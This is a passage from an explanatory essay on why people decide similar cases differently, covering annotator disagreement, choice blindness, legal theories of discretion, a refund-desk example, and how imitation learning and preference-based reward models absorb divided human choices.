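| Raise problems with progress | less likely to get high grades | 972 | 27 |
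| Correct a schedule | less likely to get high grades | 756 | 36 |

The comments suggest that advisors took the last three actions to reach students who were already in trouble. The most common reason for requesting an appointment, recorded 109 times, was that the student had missed one, had none booked or seemed disengaged. One student had no permanent home, and another had lost a place on their courses because of an unpaid bill. Such students might get lower grades than others even if the advisor helped them, so the actions might seem harmful from the numbers alone.

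When advisors gave a reason for recommending a schedule, it was always that the student had asked. Students who ask about next term's classes probably already plan to return, so the link between recommending a schedule and returning doesn't show that the advisors knew anything special. However, 81 comments show advisors adapting the schedule to the student. One student had a health condition and needed classes close together. Another was in college because of pressure from their father, so the advisor looked for classes that would inspire them.

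Two of the comments describe nearly alike cases that got different advice. Both students wanted to put off a maths course. One was struggling, planned to take the course in the summer, and had already taken two summer classes, so the advisor supported withdrawing. The other wanted a break from maths but needed more credits that autumn, and the advisor urged them to take the course. If the record said only that each student wanted to postpone maths, the advice would look inconsistent.

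Unlike the reading of the Texas files, this study had a comparison group, because the researchers also read comments about three actions that had failed the test. For two of them, the reasons were mostly routine obstacles to registration, such as unpaid bills. For the third, adjusting the balance of a student's courses, the reasons resembled those for the actions that had passed.

The comments cover only a small part of what the advisors did. The advisors gave a reason for a degree plan six times in 2,384 meetings, and they may have written more when something unusual happened. The five actions made up 67% of everything the advisors did, but that doesn't mean hidden knowledge guided two thirds of their work.

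Other records may have held some of the missing facts, as with the blood thinners in the emergency-room study. Software could find a missed appointment or an unpaid bill in the university's other systems. It would be much less likely to detect the father's pressure unless someone talked to the student.

### Asking annotators why they disagree

Annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from, normally all see the same text. This leaves less room for hidden context, so when annotators disagree, researchers mainly want to know whether someone made a mistake or the text allows more than one answer.

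Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why people disagree about which of two AI answers is better. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Three of the researchers then read a sample of these disagreements and assigned one or more causes to each. They chose answer length most often, in 38% and 44% of cases. The team concluded that over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request.

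Nobody asked the annotators for their reasons, though, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes. One answer to a question about necklaces has 356 words and the other has 53, which makes length an obvious possible cause, but that difference would exist even if it influenced no one. The Texas study has the same weakness.

About a fifth of the disagreements involved unclear requests, where the user's intent was a form of hidden context. For example, one user told the AI to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities, while the other imitated its command prompt. The annotators had to guess which the user wanted.

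In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and labelled each pair by whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. They explained each label in one sentence. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected every explanation they had given for it.

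In one pair, the first sentence gives a newspaper's price for preprinted material as possibly as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece, and the second states that it can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said that the second sentence could be true or false, because the text gives only a low price. One chose "true" and another chose "false". In the second round, everyone rejected "true", including the person who had chosen it. The annotator who had chosen "false" rejected that label too, but two colleagues found the explanation for it reasonable. Whether "false" is an error or a legitimate reading therefore depends on whether we trust the annotator who chose it or the majority of that annotator's colleagues.

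| Explanations included | Number | Different labels per pair | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that their own authors still accepted | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most colleagues accepted | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Mistakes were common. On 188 of the 500 pairs, annotators rejected something they had written themselves. But much disagreement remained even after that. These shares would probably be lower for ordinary text, because the researchers drew the pairs from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Agreement also naturally rises once the labels most colleagues dislike are removed. Someone who abandons a label after reading three other people's explanations may have noticed a mistake or simply given in.

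*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, shows that the annotation form itself can create disagreement. Its annotators sorted their disagreements into errors, differences of interpretation, and answers that were all correct at the same time. Depending on the question, they had given exactly the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of interpretation in which annotators accepted the other reading as valid.

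People can't correct a mistake they still believe. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with factual errors in AI answers to medical questions, therefore brings in outside judges. A medical expert reviews the disputed passages, and a separate fact-check compares them with authoritative publications. These checks can settle a dispute about a drug dose, but not one about whether an answer is too long, because no publication covers that.

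Annotators also have habits, like the magistrates. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that some people more readily assign several emotions to a text, and that people differ in which neighbouring emotions they treat as one. Deleting the annotators' identifiers hides these patterns. The paper also warns against treating a missing answer as a "no". One annotator named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. Leaving an item blank, calling it unclear and saying it contains no emotion are three different responses.

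### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Asking people for their reasons helps only if they know them. *Stranger than Fiction* describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they gave reasons that did not mention position. Anyone who took those answers at face value would have looked for differences between identical stockings.

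In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive, sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked for their reasons. People reported the swap in only 13% of the trials where one occurred, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In most of the others, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

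*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the experiment with 50 people who compared AI answers, and swapped each person's choice four times. Thirty-nine of them noticed none of the swaps. In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) found that people can be very sure of invented reasons when they had little basis for the decision, so a confident explanation isn't necessarily a true one. This is worrying for cases that people decide differently, because they are often close calls.

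These experiments show that people can explain a choice they never made, but they don't show that people's explanations of real choices are usually false. Some participants in *Aligning to Illusions* missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so the reasons still contained some information about it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also presents evidence, partly from pupil size, that people sometimes detect a swap without reporting it. The participants were judging strangers' faces or unfamiliar text, where there are few facts to cite and little depends on the answer.

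A magistrate's reasons are easier to check. A magistrate who says "He was in custody elsewhere, so I released him" is claiming that the man was in custody and that this changed the decision. The jail can confirm the first claim. To check the second, we would need to know how the same magistrate treats people who missed court without an excuse. Better still, the magistrate could decide a copy of the file that doesn't mention the custody, ideally after enough time to forget the original.

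### Notes made at the time

A note that someone writes while deciding has clear advantages over a later interview, because the writer hasn't had time to forget and can't be influenced by how the case turned out. If the note mentions a fact, the writer must have known it by then. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the *VariErr NLI* data, values the annotators' explanations because they record reasoning at the time of labelling instead of a later rationalisation. But a quick explanation can still be wrong, as the swapped photographs show.

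People may also write notes to protect themselves. Magistrates in Harris County have to justify every secured bond, and the form for the man who hit his wife and child includes a long passage of legal language that would fit many other defendants. The reason he got a secured bond is much clearer from the description of the assault.

Asking people to think aloud can capture their reasons before they have a decision to defend. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) had 25 doctors in specialist training think aloud as they decided how to treat the same four intensive-care patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw no AI display for one patient and different displays for the others. One patient had too much fluid in his body. Of the 19 doctors whose display for him mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had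 no display. One of the 12 said they wouldn't necessarily have thought of diuretics without the display.

All 25 doctors had the same facts about the patient, and the main difference was what their screens had shown. Someone who later compared their decisions with his chart might wrongly suspect that some doctors knew a medical fact that the others lacked. Other doctors agreed with the AI but denied that it had influenced them, and thinking aloud can't establish whether it had.

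For another patient, a display highlighted a history of heart valve disease, which can make it risky to give fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked further, found that a recent scan showed no current valve disease, and decided she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without a display gave her more than a litre, although they could have read about the same scan. People can decide differently because they notice different parts of the same record, and adding more fields to the record would not fix that.

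The researchers chose difficult cases so that the doctors' decisions would vary, and talking to an observer may have made the doctors more careful than usual. But thinking aloud can also reveal that someone had no decisive reason, which would be missing from a note written only to justify the decision. One doctor saw that colleagues had treated similar patients in different ways and concluded that "there's probably not one right answer" and that a doctor just has to choose.

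## When is it legitimate for people to decide like cases differently?

One doctor in the sepsis experiment concluded that a case had no single right answer. That is a claim about medical standards, and neither the patient's chart nor the doctor's account can confirm it. Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether such cases exist and what an official may do in them.

### Between a clear rule and a whim

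In 1956, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a talk to a group of Harvard professors about what discretion is and which values it threatens or promotes. His text, *Discretion*, appeared in print only in 2013. Dajović explains in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited* that Hart began with choices that involve no discretion. A guest who takes a martini instead of a sherry because she likes the taste is merely choosing, and a man who stands up for the national anthem is following a clear rule. Discretion lies between these cases, where no rule settles the matter but the choice has to rest on reasons that other people could accept.

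Hart then describes a young woman giving her first dinner party who wonders whether to use her best silver knives. They would look beautiful on the white tablecloth, but they are heavy, rather blunt and a little pretentious. She wants a handsome table and comfortable guests, and no rule fixes how much each matters. She thinks about what might go wrong, perhaps asks an older cousin, and decides. We could call her decision wise or foolish, but it would be odd to call it correct.

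By this account, Ravi isn't exercising discretion when he refuses people because he is tired. If discretion instead means the latitude the manual gives him, he has it but uses it badly.

Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of discretion. The first is judgment in applying a standard, as when a sergeant ordered to take his most experienced soldiers has to decide who they are. The second is having the last word, as when a baseball umpire rules on whether a runner reached the base in time. The third is having no standard to apply, as when a sergeant is ordered to take any five men. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Dworkin called only the third discretion in the strong sense. Even then, we could criticise a sergeant who sent the five men he liked least on a dangerous patrol, though not for disobeying his orders.

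If a firm's manual says to refund customers who ask late but have a serious reason, and two clerks disagree about whether a broken boiler is serious, one of them may be wrong. A wrong decision stands if nobody reviews it, but it is still wrong. Both answers are acceptable by the firm's own standards only if the manual tells staff to handle late requests as they see fit.

### What rules leave open

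In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart argues that every rule leaves some cases open, however carefully lawmakers draft it. His example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars and buses but whose wording doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and until a case like the toy car comes up, they haven't decided how much quiet they would give up for a child's fun. Whoever applies the ban has to choose, by asking whether the toy resembles the clear cases closely enough in the ways that matter.

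The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied in 1958 that the wording of a rule never settles a case by itself. Suppose locals want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but nobody was thinking of memorials when they wrote the ban. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, counts the Hart-Fuller debate among the landmarks of modern legal philosophy.

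A 30-day deadline leaves less open than the word "vehicle", because a request on day 32 is late on any reading. The deadline would need interpretation if the parcel came a week after the customer paid and the policy didn't say when the 30 days begin. Otherwise, a clerk who wants to refund a late request needs either express permission or an argument like Fuller's, that enforcing the deadline here would serve no purpose. Hart called discretion "avowed" when it is explicitly granted and "tacit" when it comes from gaps in a rule. According to Dajović, Hart thought consistency with the rest of the legal system matters more when judges are filling gaps.

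Dworkin argued that judges lack strong discretion even where the rules give no clear answer, because principles still bind them. His best-known example is an 1889 New York case in which a young man murdered his grandfather, who had left him property in his will. The law on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongdoing. Unlike rules, principles have to be weighed against each other, which is one reason Buyl and colleagues compare data annotators to judges. Hart replied that principles can also conflict, so judges may still have to choose between them.

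If Dworkin is right, two judges who give opposite answers to the same legal question can't both be correct, but both may have acted properly. Nobody may be able to tell in advance which judge will be right, so a legal system can reasonably authorise both to decide. A judge who weighs the principles carefully has then done her job even if she is mistaken. Discretion can therefore be legitimate even when a question has only one right answer.

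### How much to leave open

Lawyers call a precise instruction a rule and a broad one, such as "take reasonable care", a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out afterwards what a standard required. Kaplow separates this from how simple or complicated the law is.

Writing a detailed rule in advance saves time only if enough cases come up. Suppose the refund desk's managers need 20 hours to agree on a rule for late requests, and the rule cuts a clerk's time on each one from ten minutes to one. With 100 late requests a year, the rule saves 15 hours a year and makes up for the managers' time in the second year. With five requests a year, that would take more than 26 years.

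Rules also lead to predictable mistakes. A shop with a strict 30-day limit refuses a refund to the woman who was in hospital but gives one to the customer who wore a coat all month and returned it on day 29. A standard such as "refund when it would be fair" could avoid both mistakes, but the result depends on what the individual clerk finds fair.

Hart thought specific rules work well where few circumstances would change our minds. The law can forbid killing and list a handful of exceptions, such as self-defence. But it can't list everything a careful driver should do, because even stopping at a crossing may be wrong if someone in the car is bleeding to death. With some other rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, what matters is mainly that everyone follows the same one.

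A uniform rule can be unfair to the people it treats alike, as Harris County's old bail schedule shows. According to Manchanda and colleagues, the county had a rigid schedule that tied release for misdemeanors to the ability to pay, and many poor defendants stayed in jail. A legal settlement in 2019 gave magistrates more discretion, particularly in the more serious of these cases. Manchanda and colleagues write that detention based on wealth then fell substantially, but the study they cite for this was published in 2017, before the settlement.

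### Same evidence, different answers

The political philosopher John Rawls asked why people who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. They include conflicting evidence, vague concepts, the different weights people give to the same considerations, and the effect of people's experiences on how they weigh evidence and values. Rawls wanted to explain disagreement about morality, religion and politics in a free society, but much of his list also applies to a decision about a late refund. Ines and Tom may agree that the customer's loss and the deadline both matter and still disagree about which matters more.

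Other philosophers doubt that the same evidence can support different beliefs. In 2005, Roger White defended the Uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence can justify only one attitude towards a claim: belief, disbelief or a particular degree of confidence. *Will's First Presentation* (2017), a student seminar summary from Pomona College, points out that if White is right, it seems that people with the same evidence can't reasonably disagree.

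In one argument, White imagines a pill that gives people one of two opposite beliefs at random. If the evidence really permits both beliefs, taking the pill seems no worse than thinking the question through. Since that is absurd, White argues, the evidence can't permit both. Miriam Schoenfield, who thinks it can, replies that what we should believe also depends on our standards of reasoning. People with different but reasonable standards can reach different conclusions, and each has a reason to refuse the pill, because they expect their own reasoning to be more reliable than chance.

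This may reassure the person who holds the belief, but it is less reassuring to a customer whose refund depends on a clerk's standards. If the phone system connects callers to Ines or Tom at random, the assignment works much like White's pill for the customer.

The dispute about belief also covers only part of a clerk's decision. Suppose a caller says she was in hospital but has no proof, and Ines and Tom both think there is a 65% chance that she is telling the truth. Ines refunds people whenever their story is more likely true than false. Tom wants to be at least 80% sure, which makes sense if he thinks paying a dishonest customer is four times as bad as refusing an honest one. They disagree only about how bad each kind of mistake is. So even if White is right about belief, people with the same evidence could still reasonably act differently.

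### When reasons do not rank the options

Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone tastes a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and finds neither tastier. If the two were equally tasty, adding whipped cream that improves the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But the person may like the pie better with cream and still not find it tastier than the sorbet, so the original desserts can't have been equal. Chang calls them "on a par", meaning that they are broadly similar in value but too different in kind to be equal.

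| How the options compare | What a person should do, according to Chang |
|---|---|
| One is better | choose it |
| They are equally good | pick either, for example by tossing a coin |
| Nobody can compare them | take one, without guidance from reason |
| They are on a par | commit to one, or drift into one |

Three people with the same options can choose careers differently without any of them making a mistake. One commits to law for its financial security, and that commitment creates a new reason to choose it. Another drifts into law because it would please their parents, and a third commits to philosophy. Some philosophers think it is merely indeterminate which option is better in such cases. Chang objects that we could then settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice wouldn't be hard.

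Refunding a customer who missed the deadline by two days may be on a par with refusing. A refund spares the customer a loss, while a refusal is fair to the people who hurried to meet the deadline. A kinder letter would slightly improve the refusal, but wouldn't make it clearly better than a refund.

But most of Chang's examples are choices about the chooser's own life, such as careers, partners and desserts. Ines may become a more generous person by committing to leniency, but she is using the firm's money to do it, and Tom's customers bear the consequences of his commitment to deadlines. The firm could make the commitment instead and apply it to everyone.

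In a 1977 paper, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. As Sunstein recounts in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when their preferences between the options determine what they take, and pick when the reasons are evenly balanced, as with two identical tins of soup. Ullmann-Margalit later stressed that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by the balance of reasons rather than the stakes. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, concludes that picking can be as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances, but needs a different kind of justification.

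A shopper who picks the left-hand of two identical tins today has no reason to pick the left-hand one next week. But customers at a refund desk have an interest in being treated alike, so once one late request has been refunded, the clerks have a reason to refund the next one like it. The first decision can be arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on, even if later ones should not be.

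### The luck of the draw

The 30 customers who reached Tom without a reason for their delay did not get the refunds that Ines would have given them. Both clerks may have had a defensible view, but the customers did nothing to deserve the difference. This is why Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call such variation unwanted, and why the large differences between judges and between underwriters trouble them. A defendant is entitled to the judgment of the court rather than one judge's personal view, and a client wants the company's price rather than one underwriter's.

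A lottery can be fair when there isn't enough for everyone, as when two patients equally need one donated kidney. The refund desk has no such shortage, and its customers don't have equal chances, because someone who knows how the desk works can hang up on Tom and keep calling until Ines answers.

Equal treatment alone doesn't determine which answer the desk should give everyone. Of the 75 customers who gave no reason, 35 got refunds. Refusing all 75 would be as equal as refunding all of them, but it would take money from those 35 without giving anything to the other 40.

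Defenders of discretion often reply that people deserve individual attention. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart warns that very rigid rules settle future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they will involve. That is a good reason to treat the woman from the hospital differently from a customer who forgot the date, because their cases are not alike. It supports giving different answers to the same case only indirectly, because managers who want their clerks to listen have to trust the clerks' judgment, and their judgments will sometimes differ.

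Local knowledge can also justify deciding like cases differently. Hart notes that legislatures often let a specialist body decide what counts as a fair rate or a safe system of work in a particular industry. Likewise, two shops in different towns may have good reasons for different refund practices. But if Ines and Tom answer calls from the same queue, neither has local knowledge that the other lacks.

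An organisation can also learn from varied practice. If every clerk refused late refund requests, the firm would never find out whether refunds bring customers back. With calls reaching Ines and Tom at random, it could compare what their customers did afterwards. But this justifies the variation only while someone is making the comparison, and a planned trial would probably be more informative than waiting for two clerks to disagree.

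In some systems, people are meant to decide differently. A novelist whom one publisher rejects can try another with different tastes. If 20 publishers each have an independent 10% chance of accepting the book, the chance that at least one will is about 88%. If all 20 followed the same editor's taste, the chance would be 10%. People want this variation, so it isn't noise. Variation among clerks doesn't help a refund customer in the same way, because the customer normally gets only one clerk and one answer.

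### A test for individual decisions

Together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about a decision that a colleague might have made differently:

1. Does the rule or role leave the choice open?
2. Is the action within the range that it allows?
3. Did the decider act on permitted grounds?
4. Can the decider give reasons that someone else could examine?

A sergeant with orders to take experienced soldiers can't take novices, however good his reasons. A clerk who may grant or refuse a request still can't refuse it because of the caller's accent. The demand for reasons goes back to the Harvard professors who heard Hart's talk. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart’s Lost Essay*, they thought discretion was compatible with the rule of law if judges decided rationally, kept to their institutional role and explained their reasoning in writing.

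The grounds for a decision need a separate check because people don't always act on the reasons they give. If Tom says he is only enforcing deadlines, his manager can compare how often he makes exceptions for callers with and without a foreign accent.

The answers depend heavily on what the manual permits. Suppose a flexible manual lets staff accept requests up to seven days late, considering the length of the delay, the customer's circumstances and fairness to other customers. A strict manual tells them to refuse every late request unless the customer was ill. If the 25 customers who gave a good reason had all been ill, their refunds are acceptable under either manual. The other 75 decisions are not so simple:

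| Decisions | Flexible manual | Strict manual |
|---|---|---|
| Ines grants 30 | acceptable | not allowed |
| Tom refuses 30 | acceptable if he listens to each customer | required |
| Ravi grants 5 | allowed, but on bad grounds | not allowed |
| Ravi refuses 10 | allowed, but on bad grounds | required |

The refund file is the same in both versions, but 85 of its 100 decisions comply with the flexible manual and 65 comply with the strict one.

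Tom's decisions are legitimate under the flexible manual only if he uses his judgment. English courts allow officials with discretion to follow a general policy, as long as they remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Tom meets that condition if he would refund a caller with an unusual but convincing story. If he stops listening as soon as he sees the date, he is applying a stricter rule than the manual contains.

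### When every decision passes

Under the flexible manual, Ines and Tom may both have acted properly, but Tom's 30 customers still have a reasonable complaint against the firm. It sent similar requests to two people with opposite views and gained no local knowledge or useful comparison by doing so. Similarly, even if each examiner's reading of the Thai bar exam's grading rules was defensible, a candidate's result shouldn't depend on who marks the paper.

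Letting refused customers appeal to another clerk would help some of them, but outcomes would still depend on luck. Of the 75 customers without a reason, 35 get refunds, or 47%. If each refused customer could try once more, with the same mix of clerks and a fresh decision, the rate for people who always appeal would be 1 − (40/75)², or about 72%. The rate for people who accept the first answer would stay at 47%, so refunds would also depend on persistence.

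The manager could instead ask the clerks to agree on how to treat short delays when the customer gives no reason, and to keep their discretion for unusual cases. They might settle on three days of grace or none. Either limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but the outcome of these routine cases would no longer depend on whether the customer got Ines.

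## What does an AI system learn from divided human choices?

A firm could train an AI system on last year's decisions before the clerks have agreed on a common limit for late refunds. The system would then learn from 60 refunds and 40 refusals in cases that look identical.

In imitation learning, developers adjust a system until it gives a high probability to what people did. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), a paper on training language models to act as agents, gives the usual measure of error, which training tries to make as small as possible:

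L = −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the situation in example i, aᵢ is what the expert did, and π is the probability that the system gives to that action. If the system grants late requests with probability p, its error on the refund file is −60 log p − 40 log(1 − p):

| Probability of a refund | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.3 |
| 0.9 | 98.4 |
| 1 | infinite |

The error is smallest when the predicted probability of a refund is 0.6, the share of refunds in the file. Training therefore reproduces that share, whether the clerks decided by chance, by temperament or because some customers had been ill. The developers decide separately whether the finished agent grants 60% of requests or always takes the more common action.

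Learning the average of people's choices can be worse than learning how often they made each choice. Suppose the clerks could choose any amount but paid $100 in 60% of like cases and nothing in the rest. A system that minimises the squared error would learn to pay $60, an amount no clerk ever paid.

The system also learns only from the choices people made. As *Agent Learning via Early Experience* points out, it never observes what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so it cannot tell when a refusal was a mistake.

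### The driver who could hear

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) uses a simplified driving example to show how much a missing fact can reduce performance. Three variables describe conditions in front of the car (F), behind it (B) and to its side (S), and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Other drivers sound their horns when an odd number of the three are 1. The human driver can hear the horns, and takes action 1 if they sound and action 0 if they don't. This is always correct, so the driver's average score is 1.

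A self-driving system without a microphone also scores 1 if it has cameras for all three directions. It can't detect the horns by sound, but it can work out from the camera views whether they are sounding.

If the system also lacks a side camera, the driver's choices look divided:

| Front and back views | Driver's action if S = 0 | Driver's action if S = 1 | Share of action 1 in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
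| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Anyone who saw only the front and back views might think the driver was choosing at random. A system that copies the proportions scores 0.5 however many recordings it learns from, and so does every other rule that uses only those two views, including always taking action 1.

The example is extreme, because the other two views are useless without the side view. With most real decisions, the system would still learn something from the recorded features. But the example shows why developers should ask whether other records contain evidence of a missing fact. For example, a refund form may have no field for illness, while the customer's email mentions a hospital.

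Such traces can also build up over time. In *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (2022), Swamy describes a self-driving car whose sensors miss a stop sign. If all the other cars slow down, the system could reasonably infer that it should too. However, a system trained by ordinary imitation often fails to learn this from longer histories. An expert's action usually resembles the one before it, so the system learns to repeat its own previous action. A car that has begun to turn may then keep turning in circles.

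### When copying is good enough

A system can sometimes match an expert without knowing everything the expert knew. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim worked out when this is possible for a single decision in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020). Their condition uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

To apply it, we first delete the arrows that leave the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the result comes from something else, such as a fact that influenced both. We then look for a set of facts, all visible to the system, that blocks every such connection. If one exists, the system can match the expert's results by copying how often the expert took each action given those facts. If none exists, we can't guarantee from the diagram alone that any form of imitation will match the expert's results, although the particular numbers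 in the data sometimes make a match possible.

Their example uses highway recordings from drones, which show the positions and speeds of cars but not their tail lights. A driver who responds to the tail light of the car in front scores 1, while a system that copies how often the driver takes each action scores 0.5. Copying fails because the light influences the driver's action and also helps determine whether that action is right. If the light affected the result only through the driver's action, copying would work.

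The condition holds under some explanations for the refund file but not others. Ravi's tiredness affects the customer only through his decision, so a system that refunds the same proportion of customers as he does will get the same results on average. The same is true of differences between lenient and strict clerks if requests are assigned at random. A customer's illness is different because it affects both the clerk's decision and how much good a refund does.

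So a system can imitate noise successfully and still decide badly. The theorem guarantees only that the system does as well as the person it copies, and Ravi's decisions were not good. We also need to know the diagram before we can apply the condition, and we can't tell from records of features and choices whether the diagram should include an illness.

Kumor and colleagues extended the condition to a series of decisions. Their test works backwards from the last decision and, at each one, assumes that the system, not the expert, will make all the later ones. An early action that the system can't copy properly may then be harmless, because a later action cancels its effect. For instance, if a refund agent puts a request in the wrong queue, the mistake may not matter as long as the next step reviews every request from the beginning.

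### Learning the wrong cue

Giving the system more information can also make it perform worse. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate an ant-like robot that has to cross a maze. The expert has access to the direction the robot is facing, while the imitator instead has a compass that the wind disturbs. In training, the compass tends to point east when the expert turns right, because an eastward gust influences both. The imitator learns to turn right whenever the compass points east, and it runs into walls when the wind changes.

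The remedy is to leave out the compass and use the robot's position, joint angles and speed. Across several simulated tasks, imitators that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded, while two new methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate. Even with the right inputs, a simple imitator achieved 89% of the expert's performance in a medium-sized maze but only 71% in a large one, because small errors added up until it reached places the expert had never visited. All these methods require researchers to know the causal diagram, which is easy in a simulation they built themselves.

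*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes this kind of mistake as a persistent hazard of imitation learning. In one case, a driving system that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers have usually fixed each case separately, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for the other cases. The general remedy, asking the expert what to do in the situations the system gets itself into, is expensive.

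A refund agent could make a similar mistake. If the clerks who handle medical calls type their notes in capital letters, the agent may learn to grant requests with notes in capitals. Its decisions would match the records very well until a software change altered how the notes were capitalized.

### What the expert saw and what nobody saw

Some missing influences were unknown to the expert too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat these separately from facts that the expert knew and the record lacks. Their example is airline tickets. Staff set the profit margin using what they know about seasons and events, none of which is in the data. The final price also depends on operating costs, which staff don't know when they set the margin. In their model:

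action = expert's rule(recorded state, facts the expert saw) + disturbance

An imitator should try to recover the part of each choice that the disturbance didn't cause, but ordinary imitation confuses the two. For example, if fuel is expensive for two weeks, ticket prices will be high in both weeks, and the system may mistakenly conclude that staff raise prices because last week's prices were high.

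The proposed method avoids this by starting from records old enough that the current disturbance can't have affected them. It first learns to predict, from that older history, how the situation will develop and what action will follow. It then trains the imitator on these predicted histories, so that on average its actions match the predicted ones. In the notation of the paper, the imitator's rule π has to satisfy

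E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

where aₜ is the current action, hₜ is the history up to now, and hₜ₋ₖ is the history up to k steps ago.

This works only under fairly strong assumptions. The disturbance must simply add to the action and be unrelated to the disturbance k steps earlier. Developers need to know k or an upper limit for it, which they generally can't check from the data. The older history must still help predict the present. Shao and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit every field, singling out health care, where hidden influences often don't simply add to the action.

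The researchers tested the new method on simulated ticket sales, with 40 sequences of 500 decisions each. On a scale where random decisions score 0 and the expert scores 1, ordinary imitation stayed close to 0, even when it could use the whole history. The new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the researchers raised k from 1 to 20, because events 20 steps earlier reveal little about current demand.

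Even when the method succeeds, the imitator learns only the expert's average action given what the history reveals. If the history contains no sign of a school holiday, the imitator won't know about it. A refund file with one decision per customer has no earlier steps to use. The disturbance also differs from noise in Kahneman's sense, because it comes from fuel prices and not from the staff's judgment. Still, separating the disturbance from what the staff knew is useful for deciding what to collect. Interviewing staff could uncover their seasonal knowledge, but nobody at the airline could explain the effect of costs they hadn't seen.

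### How the majority's favourite can lose

Developers of chatbots also train them on annotators' choices between two answers to the same request. A reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual reward model assumes that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

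where u is the score. Each answer gets one score, although the annotators may have wanted different things.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to learn any set of scores, and annotators who see every pair equally often.

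Suppose annotators compare three replies to a customer who is two days late: a refund, a voucher and a refusal. Sixty per cent rank the refund first, then the voucher, then the refusal. The other 40% think a refund is unfair to punctual customers, so they rank the voucher first, then the refusal, then the refund.

| Reply | Wins against refund | Wins against voucher | Wins against refusal | Borda count |
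|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Voucher | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The voucher gets the highest score, even though most annotators like the refund best. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. The voucher wins more comparisons in total than the refund because everyone prefers it to a refusal. The best-fitting scores imply that 42% of annotators prefer the refund to the voucher, although 60% actually do.

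If the developers had left out the refusal, the refund would have won with 60%. So the winner can depend on comparisons with an option that nobody likes best. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer the refund pretended to like the voucher least, the voucher's Borda count would fall to 40%, the refusal's would rise to 50%, and the refund would win.

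The voucher may still be a sensible choice, because nobody ranks it last. But the developers may not know that they have adopted a voting rule, or that the rule favours compromises.

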